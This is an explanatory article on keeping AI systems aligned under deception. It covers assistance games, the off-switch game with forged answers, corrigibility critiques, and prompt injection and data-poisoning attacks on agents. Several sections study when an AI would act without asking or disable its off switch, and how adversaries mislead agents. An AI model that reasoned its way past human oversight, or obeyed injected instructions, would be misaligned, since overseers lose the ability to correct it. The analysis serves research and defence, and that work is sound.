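# Keeping AI systems aligned with human goals under deception and uncertain inputs

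## Russell's argument, assistance games, and four ways to mislead a machine

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act on the goals of the people they serve. Much of it deals with systems that have the wrong goal, but a system with a good goal, or a good way of learning one, can still do harm because someone lied to it or its information is out of date. The person or body whose goals the system should serve is its *principal*. An *adversary* is someone who chooses false or misleading inputs to turn the system against those goals, such as a fraudster writing to a company's email assistant or an enemy officer trying to fool a drone.

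Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, thinks that machines should be unsure what people want and should learn it from what people say and do. This well-known alignment proposal looks especially vulnerable to lies, because a machine that learns its goal from evidence can learn the wrong goal from forged evidence.

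### From a fixed objective to an uncertain one

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model". People define an objective and the machine finds actions that achieve it. A chess program looks for moves that win, and a route planner looks for the shortest road. Economics and control theory follow the same pattern, with a utility to maximize or a cost to minimize. The standard model works well in a laboratory, where a robot that can only roll to the elevator and greet a visitor has few ways to behave unexpectedly.

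The trouble starts when a machine can do many things in a world that nobody has fully described. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food and family turned to gold too. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a more ordinary example from Russell's textbook, in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. Its best plan is to dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again. A *reward function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is for the principal, and the one these designers wrote counted the wrong thing. Russell claims that this will keep happening with capable machines in the open world. The reason, as summarized in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), is that nobody can list every goal, exception and caveat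 with the right weight on each, or even know what they all are.

A wrong objective would matter less if people could always stop the machine and correct it. Russell thinks a capable machine will interfere, even if it doesn't fear death. Almost any task goes better if the machine keeps running and has more resources, so both become subgoals. Russell writes in *AI*, a set of lecture slides, that it is "hard to fetch the coffee after you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Russell and colleagues, 2016) showed in a simple model that a machine that takes its reward function for granted has an incentive to disable its off switch unless the human is perfectly rational.

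Some critics reject this step. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in 2019 that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would also have the common sense to see that Midas did not mean his wish literally. Even if Mitchell is right, common sense is a weak defence against a competent liar, since sensible people fall for forged letters.

Russell's remedy is to change what the machine aims at. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, restates three principles from the 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In paraphrase:

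1. The machine has one objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can.
2. At the start it does not know what those preferences are.
3. What it learns about them comes, in the end, from human behaviour.

"Behaviour" includes choices, failures to act, commands, requests, permissions, and even the objects and institutions people have made. The machine therefore treats an order as evidence about its objective rather than as the objective itself. Conn (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, quotes Russell saying that a request is evidence of what someone really wants but "not ground truth". A robot designed this way would have asked Midas whether he also wanted his relatives turned to gold.

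*If We Succeed* points out that a machine that is unsure of its goal, but can never learn more about it, can average over the possible goals and pursue the average as a fixed objective. This approach fails only if the machine can receive further evidence about the goal. The safety that Russell hopes to gain therefore depends on information passing from people to the machine while it runs, and an adversary who can insert false information is attacking the mechanism meant to make the machine safe.

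Russell still holds the position, though he now dislikes the label. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reported an interview he gave in October 2026, after OpenAI scrapped a planned model that had behaved deceptively in tests. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same interview, Russell regrets introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014. People took it to mean a machine that knows exactly what we want, which he calls unattainable. He also rejects the idea of aligning a system once and then leaving it to run. He thinks the machine has to keep learning, and so needs continued input from people.

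### The assistance game

Researchers already had a technique called *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers what someone wants by finding the reward function that their behaviour serves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with using it directly. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot watching someone in the morning might learn to want coffee itself instead of learning to make it for the human. The second, which is harder to fix, is that the technique assumes the human acts as if nobody were watching. A person who wants help will explain, point and demonstrate, because simply making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot how to make it.

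Their answer was a model they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell now calls an *assistance game*. It is a game in the economist's sense, a decision problem with more than one player. The players are a "human or principal" and a robot. They share one reward function, which contains a parameter, θ, that represents what the human cares about. Chance sets the starting state of the world and the value of θ, and only the human sees θ. On each turn, both players see the current state, act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. The world then moves to its next state and the players take another turn. Later rewards usually count for a little less.

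The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ. After each human action, it applies Bayes' rule by multiplying the probability of each θ by the chance that a person with that θ would have taken that action, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. The robot's *belief* is the resulting list of probabilities.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with office supplies. The human makes two items by hand, in any mix of paperclips and staples. Then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. A human with θ = 0.52 slightly prefers paperclips and, acting alone, would make two. If the robot starts with every θ equally likely and reads this as ordinary behaviour, it concludes that θ is above 0.5, estimates an average of 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to the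 human. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot infers that the human values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.04 on the handmade items but gains 3.2 from the robot's. Because they share the reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without anyone programming in either behaviour.

The published example has no forger, but one is easy to add. Suppose the human strongly prefers paperclips, with θ = 0.9, and someone swaps the two paperclips for two staples before the robot looks. The robot then makes 90 staples, worth 9 to the human, instead of 90 paperclips, worth 81. An assistant is useful because a small human act can steer a large machine act, but this also gives an attacker a reason to forge the small act.

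Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that there is always a best pair of strategies in which the robot's behaviour depends only on the current state of the world and its belief about θ. This makes the game far easier to solve, but it also gives an adversary a single target, because that belief contains everything the robot has learned about its principal. If the belief is corrupted, the robot will competently carry out the wrong plan. Economists study a related problem in which an employer must find incentives for an employee who has his own interests. The robot has no interests of its own, so any misalignment in the model comes from what it does not know. Someone who controls what the robot learns can therefore make it serve them instead of its principal.

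### A forged request

The following example is an illustration invented for this reference, and its numbers come from no published study. A planning system chooses routes for supply trucks. Its operator cares mainly about safety or mainly about speed, and the system starts from even odds between the two. There is a long route and a short one. An operator who wants safety asks for the long route 90% of the time. One who wants speed asks for it 20% of the time, perhaps because a bridge is down. A message comes in asking for the long route, and Bayes' rule gives:

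belief in "safety" = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.82

Suppose that an adversary forges 30% of the messages and always asks for the long route. With a safety-minded operator, the chance that a given message asks for the long route becomes 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.93. With a speed-minded operator, it becomes 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.44. Because the two kinds of operator were equally likely to begin with, the correct probability that the operator is safety-minded, given a message asking for the long route, is 0.93 ÷ (0.93 + 0.44), or about 0.68.

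A machine that ignores forgery stays at 0.82. Its arithmetic and its aim of serving the operator are both fine, but it has the wrong model of where messages come from. This error can change what the machine does. Suppose the system dispatches the trucks by itself above 0.75, and below that *defers*, meaning that it proposes an action and lets the human approve it or stop it. The machine that ignores forgery then sends the trucks, while one that allows for forgery falls below the threshold and checks with the human first.

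But the correction works only against a forger who always writes "long". A request for the short route lowers belief in "safety" to 0.11 with or without the correction, because that forger cannot have sent it. An adversary who works this out will start forging short-route requests, and the corrected machine will treat them all as genuine.

### Four routes of deception

In the assistance game, the robot observes the true state of the world and the human's true actions, knows that the human took them, and starts with a sensible prior and a sound model of how people behave. An adversary can attack any of these. The military examples below are hypothetical.

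One way to mislead the machine is to give it false evidence about what its principal wants. An attacker could doctor records of the principal's past decisions, or stage a scene that draws a misleading reaction from the real principal. In a military setting, an enemy might alter a planning system's logs so that a cautious commander appears to accept heavy losses.

An adversary can deceive a machine about the world without changing what it believes about its principal. *Safe AI*, Russell's slide lecture surveying weaknesses of current systems, shows altered road signs that an image classifier mistakes for different signs. Militaries have long used similar tricks, such as placing inflatable tanks in an empty field, which a surveillance drone can report as an armoured brigade. The drone's goal is intact, but the action it takes to pursue that goal is still wrong.

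Lies about who is speaking are now an everyday problem for AI agents, systems that send emails or run software on a user's behalf. Many of these lies work by *prompt injection*, hiding instructions in material that a language model reads as part of its task. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, describe attackers who put a "system" tag on their own text so that the model mistakes where it came from. They also describe an email asking for a travel refund and claiming that the department head has approved it, so lies about the speaker can overlap with lies about who has given permission. On a battlefield, an enemy could use a captured radio to order a drone home in its commander's name. The forged truck request belongs both here and under false evidence about wants, since it uses a false sender to plant a false goal.

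An enemy can also deceive a machine months before the mission through *data poisoning*, which means planting false or harmful examples in the data that a model trains on or looks things up in. The enemy might add pictures of its rocket launchers, labelled as farm machinery, to public photo collections and wait for a contractor to train a target-recognition model on them. Russell's slides cite work on undetectable backdoors, a severe form of tampering with a trained model. The model behaves well on all normal inputs but gives the attacker's chosen answer on specially designed ones.

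Russell knows all this but discusses it elsewhere. The discussion of bad actors in *If We Succeed* concerns a "Dr. Evil" who deploys an unsafe machine, a threat Russell compares to malware, rather than someone who feeds false evidence to a safe one. *Safe AI* contains a small probability model of liars, in a part on cybersecurity. Honest people have one login each, while dishonest people have many, which recommend one another. The model's prior is that about 95% of people are honest, and the traffic is used to infer which logins share an owner. A designer could mathematically put the same kind of suspicion into an assistance game, as the step from 0.82 to 0.68 does on a small scale, but would have to guess what the liars will do.

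### Why an adversary is worse than noise

Assistance games already allow for human mistakes, but lies are not just another kind of error. Russell's example of a mistake is a lost game of chess. A machine that took every move as deliberate would infer that the loser wanted to lose, so it has to model how people go wrong. A common model in inverse reinforcement learning makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value to the person. Under this model, people often confuse two options that are about equally good and almost never choose a ruinous one. The model doesn't fit an adversary, who looks for the ruinous option.

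Random errors also tend to average out over many messages. Suppose a bad radio link replaces 30% of the truck messages with a coin flip. A speed-minded operator then appears to ask for the long route 29% of the time and a safety-minded one 78% of the time, so a few dozen messages are enough to tell them apart. Now suppose instead there is a 30% chance that an adversary controls the channel and writes every message. After one long-route request, the machine should assign a probability of 0.68 to "safety". After three in a row the probability is 0.73, but after ten it is only 0.64, because a real safety-minded operator would probably have asked for the short route at least once by then, so forgery has become a more likely explanation. A machine that ignores forgery assigns 0.99 after three messages and is practically certain after ten.

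Outdated information falls in between. Nobody chose it to do damage, but its errors don't average out, because every copy of an old record repeats the same mistake.

Adversaries also learn what the defender trusts. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), a study of how language models' instructions affect their handling of phishing emails, observes that the more reliably a cue separates honest mail from fraud, the more precisely an attacker can imitate it. Models that followed a narrow instruction to check whether domains matched were fooled by attackers who had arranged matching domains, while models that went beyond the instruction and kept reading the content resisted the attack. An *adaptive attack* is one designed with knowledge of the defence it must beat. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes the basic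 method, in which the attacker keeps the malicious task but changes whatever evidence the defence inspects, for instance by presenting the instruction as urgent data for the assistant to pass on.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generalize this in a claim they call informal. For any fact that would make an action appropriate, an adversary can assert that fact. If the agent cannot check, accepting such claims lets the lie through, while a rule that rejects them also blocks the honest employee whose department head really did approve the refund. The argument seems right as far as it goes, but it depends heavily on the agent being unable to check. *Authentication*, usually a cryptographic check that a message comes from the person it claims to come from, gives the agent evidence about the sender that a forger cannot easily produce. It does not protect against the inflatable tanks, or against a genuine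 commander who has seen the same false photographs.

### A failure of alignment or of security?

Researchers disagree about what to call it when someone fools a system that had sound aims. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines AI safety, including alignment with human intent, by how a system behaves in "non-adversarial environments", which leaves deliberate attacks to security. There is a decent case for this. If a loyal clerk pays a forged invoice, a sensible employer starts checking signatures rather than working on the clerk's loyalty. Security engineers also assume an opponent from the outset, while the basic assistance game does not. Russell's own slides put adversarial attacks and misaligned objectives under separate headings. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues for keeping "alignment" and "safety" separate because methods borrowed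 from safety engineering depend on distinguishing what a system is required to do from what makes it safe.

The other camp starts from what an agent is for. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) counts an action as aligned only if it carries out the user's intent, stays within the authority the user granted, and is "free of injected control". That makes a hijacked agent misaligned by definition, which settles the question a bit too easily. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) gives more of a reason by treating prompt injection as a symptom of systems that cannot track which instructions carry authority. It is hard to see how a machine could serve a principal without knowing whose instructions count. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) argues that successful attacks undermine attempts to solve value alignment, because clever wording gets past the restraints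 learned in training. But it mainly concerns users who trick a model into producing forbidden text, so it only indirectly supports a claim about outsiders who deceive a machine into acting against its principal.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant whose user had asked only for a summary, so it should have sent no replies. Some of the emails falsely claimed that the assistant had authority to reply. Matching emails made no such claim and said only that an automated reply would be fine. The model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, replied to 54.0% of the emails with the lie and 49.8% of those without it. Removing the lie lowered the rate by only about four points, when it should have fallen close to zero if deception were the whole problem. The emails without the lie did invite a reply, and the experiment covers one model on constructed emails. Still, most of these failures seem to come from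 a poor grasp of what the user had delegated, which checking signatures would not fix.

The answer also depends on how the machine is misled. When an adversary lies about the world, the machine's belief about what its principal wants stays intact, and the comparison with the clerk holds. Forged evidence about what the principal wants corrupts that belief, and an assistance-game robot has no separate copy of the true goal protected from its inputs. After enough forged messages, it pursues the wrong goal as confidently as a machine built with one, and the principal will find it about as hard to correct. A laboratory that tested this robot only on honest inputs would judge it aligned.

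## The off-switch game and what a forged answer changes

The most important message a principal can send a machine is an order to stop, and someone else may be able to forge it. *The Off-Switch Game* analyzes when a machine that is unsure of its goal would let its human send that order. Russell and colleagues proved that it always would if the human answers rationally. They describe the game as a stand-in for messier situations, some involving deception, but no one in the game itself lies. Adding a liar takes only a line of arithmetic and can reverse the result.

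### Act, ask or switch off

The robot is considering one action, which is worth U to the human. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability for each value U might take. The robot moves first and can act at once, bypassing the human (for instance by disabling the off switch), announce the action and wait, or switch itself off for a payoff of zero. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or presses the switch. Both players receive the same payoff.

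| Robot's move | Human presses the switch | Human lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ask and wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets an action worth U go ahead. The robot's incentive to ask is the value of asking minus the value of the best thing it could do alone:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

E means the average over the robot's belief about U. If Δ is positive, a robot that acts in its human's interest will ask.

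Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from Russell's *Human Compatible*. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 18 on average, which is 8 more than booking at once, so Δ is 8.

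Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper generalizes this. A rational human lets the action go ahead exactly when U is at least zero. Asking is then worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero, which can't be lower than the plain average of U or lower than zero. So Δ is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The exact value is

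Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0)}

The robot's incentive to ask is the smaller of the expected gain from good actions and the expected harm from bad ones. For the hotel, these are 18 and 8, so the incentive is 8. The theorem holds even for a very confident robot, though the incentive becomes small. If the booking is worth between −10 and 90, booking at once has an expected value of 40 and asking has an expected value of 40.5, so the incentive is 0.5.

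The robot has a reason to wait for the human's choice only if that choice carries information about U. Russell and colleagues point out that if the switch went off at random, the robot could never do better by asking than by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off.

Corollary 1 covers a robot that is certain of its goal. Suppose it is sure the action is worth 10, and the human wrongly refuses one time in a hundred. Asking is worth 9.9 and acting is worth 10, so the robot acts. It would defer only to a perfectly rational human, and even then it would gain nothing by asking.

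A robot that is sure of its goal may still have something to learn from the human, who may know facts about the world that the robot doesn't. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, calls an agent "settled" only if it is sure both of its objective and of its own competence in pursuing it. For a settled agent, the human's power to intervene is a drawback, whatever the goal. Clark argues that even concern for human welfare wouldn't protect the off switch, because such an agent could steer the few people who control the switch without hurting anyone. An agent that expects to make mistakes has a reason to keep those people free to correct it.

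### Humans who make mistakes

No human is perfectly rational. Russell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of whether something has gone wrong.

For human mistakes they use the usual exponential model from inverse reinforcement learning, which here becomes

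π(U) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U/β))

When β is close to zero the human is rational, and when β is very large the answer is a coin flip. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to ask becomes

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and π′(U) is how quickly the chance of approval rises as the action gets better. The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if people overruled it at random. The robot weighs this loss against its own uncertainty multiplied by how well the human tells good actions from bad. The toddler has poor judgement and the car has little uncertainty, so the car keeps driving.

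Russell and colleagues tested whether designers should make every robot extremely unsure, using a version of the game where a designer builds a robot for an unknown customer and the robot sees only a noisy estimate of what the customer wants. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to ask but less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

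### When someone forges the answer

This calculation is original to this reference. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. A rational, honest human approves the action only when it is good, so asking first has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8.

Now put an adversary on the line between the human and the robot, who reverses the answer with probability q. A good action goes ahead only if the answer arrives intact, and a bad one goes ahead only if it doesn't:

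value of asking = 0.8 × (1 − q) × 10 − 0.2 × q × 20 = 8 − 12q

At q = 1/3, asking is worth 4, the same as acting. When q is higher, a robot that cares only about its human does better by acting without asking. This gives it a reason to bypass its off switch, even though neither it nor the human has made a mistake.

Letting the robot hear the answer before deciding doesn't help. If more than 1/3 of answers are forged, a "no" is so likely to be forged that the action is still worth taking, so the robot would go ahead anyway. Above 2/3, the answers become useful again because the robot can do the opposite of what it hears. An adversary who wants the robot to ignore the human should therefore forge between 1/3 and 2/3 of the answers.

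Many adversaries can't reverse answers at will. If an adversary can only block approvals, for instance by jamming the channel when the robot treats silence as a refusal, asking is worth 8 − 8q and the threshold rises to 1/2. This weaker attack may be more common. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) observes that jamming a signal may be easier than fabricating a valid, authenticated message, although with physical sensors it can be easier to create a false signal than to suppress a real one. If an adversary can only forge approvals, asking is worth 8 − 4q, which never falls below 4, because at worst the robot takes an action it would have taken anyway.

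If the robot starts out more pessimistic, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, acting at once is worth −2, and its best move without the human is to switch itself off. Asking an honest human is worth 6. If the answer is reversed with probability q, asking is worth 6 − 14q, so the robot should switch itself off when q is above 3/7. An adversary who wants to disable the robot can therefore do so by reversing the human's answers often enough.

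| What the adversary can do | Action good with probability 0.8 | Action good with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse any answer | 8 − 12q; act unasked above 1/3 | 6 − 14q; switch off above 3/7 |
| Only block approvals | 8 − 8q; act unasked above 1/2 | 6 − 6q; never worse than switching off |
| Only forge approvals | 8 − 4q; never worse than acting | 6 − 8q; switch off above 3/4 |

The threshold for reversed answers is the smaller of two quantities, the expected gain from good actions and the expected harm from bad ones, divided by their sum. In the optimistic case these are 8 and 4, so the threshold is 1/3. It cannot exceed 1/2, and it shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If the action is good with probability 0.99, the gain is 9.9, the harm is 0.2 and the threshold is about 2%. So the better a robot predicts what its principal wants, the lower the rate of forgery at which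 it should start to ignore the principal's answers.

Neth had already found this effect in the hotel example. With the booking worth between −10 and 90, Rob does better to book without asking once Alice's answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time. Neth was considering noisy channels and people who lie or deceive themselves about what they want, but the same arithmetic applies to forged answers. The example also shows a difference between hearing Alice's answer and being bound by it, which the original paper treats as closely analogous. At an error rate of 2%, hearing the answer and then choosing freely is worth 40, while being bound by it is worth slightly less, so Rob has a reason to avoid obeying the answer but still no reason to avoid hearing it.

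Neth accepts that a robot with a sensible prior shouldn't defer to answers that are probably false. But the robot's deference was supposed to protect people from designers' mistakes about the reward function. Once answers can mislead, whether the robot defers depends on its prior, and a good prior over human preferences is presumably just as hard to write down as a good reward function. I think Neth is right, and that this is the most damaging objection to using the theorem as a guarantee.

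### Doubting the genuine order

All these thresholds assume that the robot knows q. In practice it has to estimate how often someone is lying to it, and an adversary can push that estimate in either direction.

In the earlier optimistic case, acting is worth 4 and asking an honest human is worth 8. A robot that trusts every answer when an adversary is reversing half of them ends up with 2, which is less than if it had never asked. A robot that believes half the answers are forged when all of them are genuine acts at once and ends up with 4 instead of 8. It also carries out every harmful action that its human would have stopped. An adversary could cause this second outcome without a single successful forgery, because a few clumsy attempts that the robot detects and learns from might be enough to make it suspicious.

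So an adversary gains both by forging orders and by making the machine doubt real ones. German night-fighter pilots faced the same problem during the Second World War, when German speakers working for the Royal Air Force impersonated German air-defence officers over the radio and redirected the pilots or told them to land. A pilot who obeyed every order could end up on the ground during a raid, but one who knew about the trick might ignore a real controller.

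Nuclear command has its own version of this problem, called the "always/never" dilemma. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* credits the name to Peter Feaver. The weapons should always launch on a legitimate order and never launch without one, but measures that help meet one requirement can make the other harder to meet. Arceneaux argues that states endanger strategic stability if their command systems let lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis.

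A designer can escape part of the dilemma when one error is much less harmful than the other. If a household robot obeys every order to stop, a forger can waste the robot's time but can't use those orders to make it do anything harmful. But a forged stop order could do serious harm if the machine is an aircraft in flight or a truck carrying medicine. The off-switch game gives switching off a value of zero, which is only a choice of scale, but it makes stopping look safer than it sometimes is. Authenticating commands lowers q and so helps with both errors, as long as the adversary can't steal the keys and the machine has good reason to trust the check.

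### A wrong prior or a wrong reward model

Critics had found other gaps in the theorem before anyone considered forged answers. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens when programmers make a mistake in the robot's model of human preferences. In Carey's example, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a gamble worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. One robot in ten has a sign error, so it values the gamble at either 2 or 54. Both values are greater than 1, so the faulty robot takes the gamble whatever the human says. Giving the human an off switch doesn't help, because the robot is sure that carrying on is better. The human loses 50 in one case out of twenty, which is enough to make the game a losing one on average.

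Carey then hard-codes the robot to obey a shutdown order. The human can now ask for the safe action and shut down any robot that starts the gamble, for an average payoff of 0.9. But the fix fails if the faulty robot can take a route where nobody can press the button. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't work well either, since a large reward makes robots without the fault shut down too. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be a small module that engineers can verify, and should work even when the rest of the system is badly wrong.

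*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) returns to the issue, and Gleave replies to Carey in a comment on the post. Gleave writes that every method can fail if someone implements it wrongly and that, to Gleave's knowledge, the original researchers never believed they had solved the problem under Carey's assumptions. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it is less reassuring to anyone facing an adversary, because poisoned training data could give a robot the same wrong prior that Carey attributes to a programmer.

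*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes making deference a separate value, ranked above the robot's task, instead of relying on uncertainty about the goal to produce it. The paper proves a limit on the probability of a safety violation even when the robot has learned each value imperfectly. This approach deals with much of Carey's worry, but it also makes a forged order more powerful. A robot that puts deference first, or contains a module that obeys every shutdown command, needs a way to check who sent the command.

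### Other kinds of human error

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, objected that the original analysis of human error relied on unrealistic assumptions. Beliefs don't have to follow a bell curve, and people don't make mistakes only when little is at stake. Their version allows any belief and any pattern of mistakes. The robot needs just five numbers: the probability p that the action is good, its average value when good (g) and when bad (b, a negative number), and the probability that the human answers correctly in each case (r and s). The proof of their main theorem gives

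value of asking = p · r · g + (1 − p) · (1 − s) · b

The theorem as printed has s where the proof has 1 − s. This must be a typo, because the printed version implies that a human who never makes mistakes would approve every bad action.

To derive this, Wängberg and colleagues treat a human who sometimes errs as a rational player who sometimes wants the exact opposite of what is good for the human. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, call this counterintuitive. It is a counterintuitive way to describe a tired or confused person, but it fits an adversary who reverses answers well. Setting both r and s to 1 − q gives 8 − 12q, and changing only one of them gives the weaker attacks in the table above.

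Benavoli and colleagues also object that the robot in the 2017 model never learns what the human prefers. In their version, the robot first estimates the human's preferences from a set of choices the human makes, such as which of two risotto recipes tastes better. The human can make mistakes both in these choices and when deciding whether to press the switch. The main result still holds in this setting. With an error-prone human, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not. In 1,000 simulations where the robot learned from 30 noisy choices, a robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred to the human, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

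In the off-switch game, a human whose choices follow the model without random noise has no incentive to deceive the robot, because the robot is trying to maximize the human's payoff. This result doesn't cover a forger, who has different interests from the human and isn't a player in the game.

### Questions that cost something

The original game lasts one round, and the robot can question the human without penalty. Freedman and Gleave changed these assumptions one at a time. Their repeated game has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. In the first round, the robot proposes the bad action and the human tells it to shut down. With 99 rounds left, the robot does better to skip a turn and propose the other action, so it doesn't shut down. Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the human a third reply, "wait". A human who still chooses "shut down" is telling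 the robot that nothing else is worth trying.

The burden of asking is harder to fix. People have to listen to each proposal and think about it, and a household robot that asks before it touches a couch cushion is practically useless. The best robot will therefore sometimes act without asking. In the forged-answer example, subtracting 1 from the payoff for each question lowers the threshold from 1/3 to 1/4, so an adversary who can keep the human busy doesn't need to forge as many answers.

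Freedman and Gleave think these failures may be fairly mild. The disobedient robots in their examples usually pause or gather more information, and are unlikely to carry out a proposal the human has just rejected. But when answers can be forged, the robot has reason to carry out the rejected proposal once q is above 1/3, even if the rejection was genuine.

Asking a human before acting can be worthwhile even when asking itself causes some loss. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to many steps, with the off-switch game as a special case. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, builds on it and calculates when asking is worthwhile. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot detects that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator can't see. Taking an item from the shelf at high speed would cause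 an average loss of 840 for a certain type of operator, while asking causes a loss of 100. The robot should ask if the probability that it has this type of operator is above 100 ÷ 840, or about 12%. It estimates the probability at 50%, so it should ask.

Even so, the robot may stay silent. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, and that a safe retrieval would be worth 430. On those numbers the retrieval is worth 49 on average, so the operator would approve it if asked. A robot that foresees this skips the question, saves the 100, and brings down the stack. The problem goes away if both understand that a question means danger, because the operator will then stop the robot when it asks. But this depends on the operator trusting the warning, and an adversary who can send false alarms could teach the operator to ignore it.

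Neth adds that some robots might not value answers even when they are free and honest. A robot designed to give extra weight to the worst case may avoid information that might mislead it. Bayes' rule is also too hard to compute exactly in large problems, and a robot that expects to update badly can have good reason to turn down free evidence. A referee suggested that designers could avoid building risk-averse robots of the first kind. Neth replies that many people are risk-averse and may want machines that are too.

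The theorem also assumes that the human knows what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when the human and the machine each see only part of the situation, the machine can have reason to disable its off switch even if the human is perfectly rational.

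## Theorems on aligned partners who see different things

The off-switch theorem can fail when the human and the machine each have information that the other lacks, which researchers call *partial observability*. Suppose a drone can detect trucks on a road, and its operator knows which convoys are friendly. If an enemy jams the radio link, they can't share this information. If the enemy puts decoys on the road, the drone reports trucks that aren't there, and the operator has no other view of the road to check the report against.

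Several theorems cover cases where a human and a machine share a goal but have different information. They show that even a machine with exactly the right goal can have good reason to act without asking the human, or to hide things from them.

Recent work on assistance games often leaves this problem out. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), only the human has private information. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), both players know the machine's starting probabilities, so the human can work out what the machine believes.

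### The File Deletion Game

In the main example of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a human wants to delete some files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The machine obtains some code for the job. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, which works on 1.0, or modern code, which works on 2.0, and only the machine knows which. It can run the code at once, ask first, or drop the job for a payoff of 0. Running the code gives both players the following payoff:

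| Human's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the old system, while legacy code fails harmlessly on the new one.

If the machine always asks, the human must decide without knowing which kind of code is waiting. On version 1.0, approving it is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0, approving it is worth 2 on average, so the human approves. The four combinations are equally likely, so the expected payoff is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.

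Now suppose the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human answers as before. Legacy code yields 3 or −1, depending on the version. Modern code yields 5 on version 2.0 and 0 on version 1.0, where the human refuses. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 7/4, which is higher than for any other pair of strategies.

Running legacy code without asking gains 3 on version 1.0, where the human would have refused it. It loses 1 on version 2.0, but asking wouldn't prevent that, because the human can't see which kind of code is waiting and approves everything on that version. A human who knows the machine's strategy can also infer that any code it asks about is modern. If the machine could tell the human which kind of code it had, the human could approve only the good combinations, for an expected payoff of 2.

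### When the machine should always ask

The paper proves that the machine can always ask the human without losing anything if it knows nothing useful that the human lacks. The exact condition is that someone who knows the human's observations would learn nothing more about the situation from the machine's, though the human doesn't have to know everything. Conversely, if the human's observations add nothing to the machine's, there is a best strategy in which the machine never asks.

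A second version of the game shows that, between these extremes, a better-informed human does not always get more questions. The operating system is now equally likely to be 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and there are two equally likely types of code.

| Human's system | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
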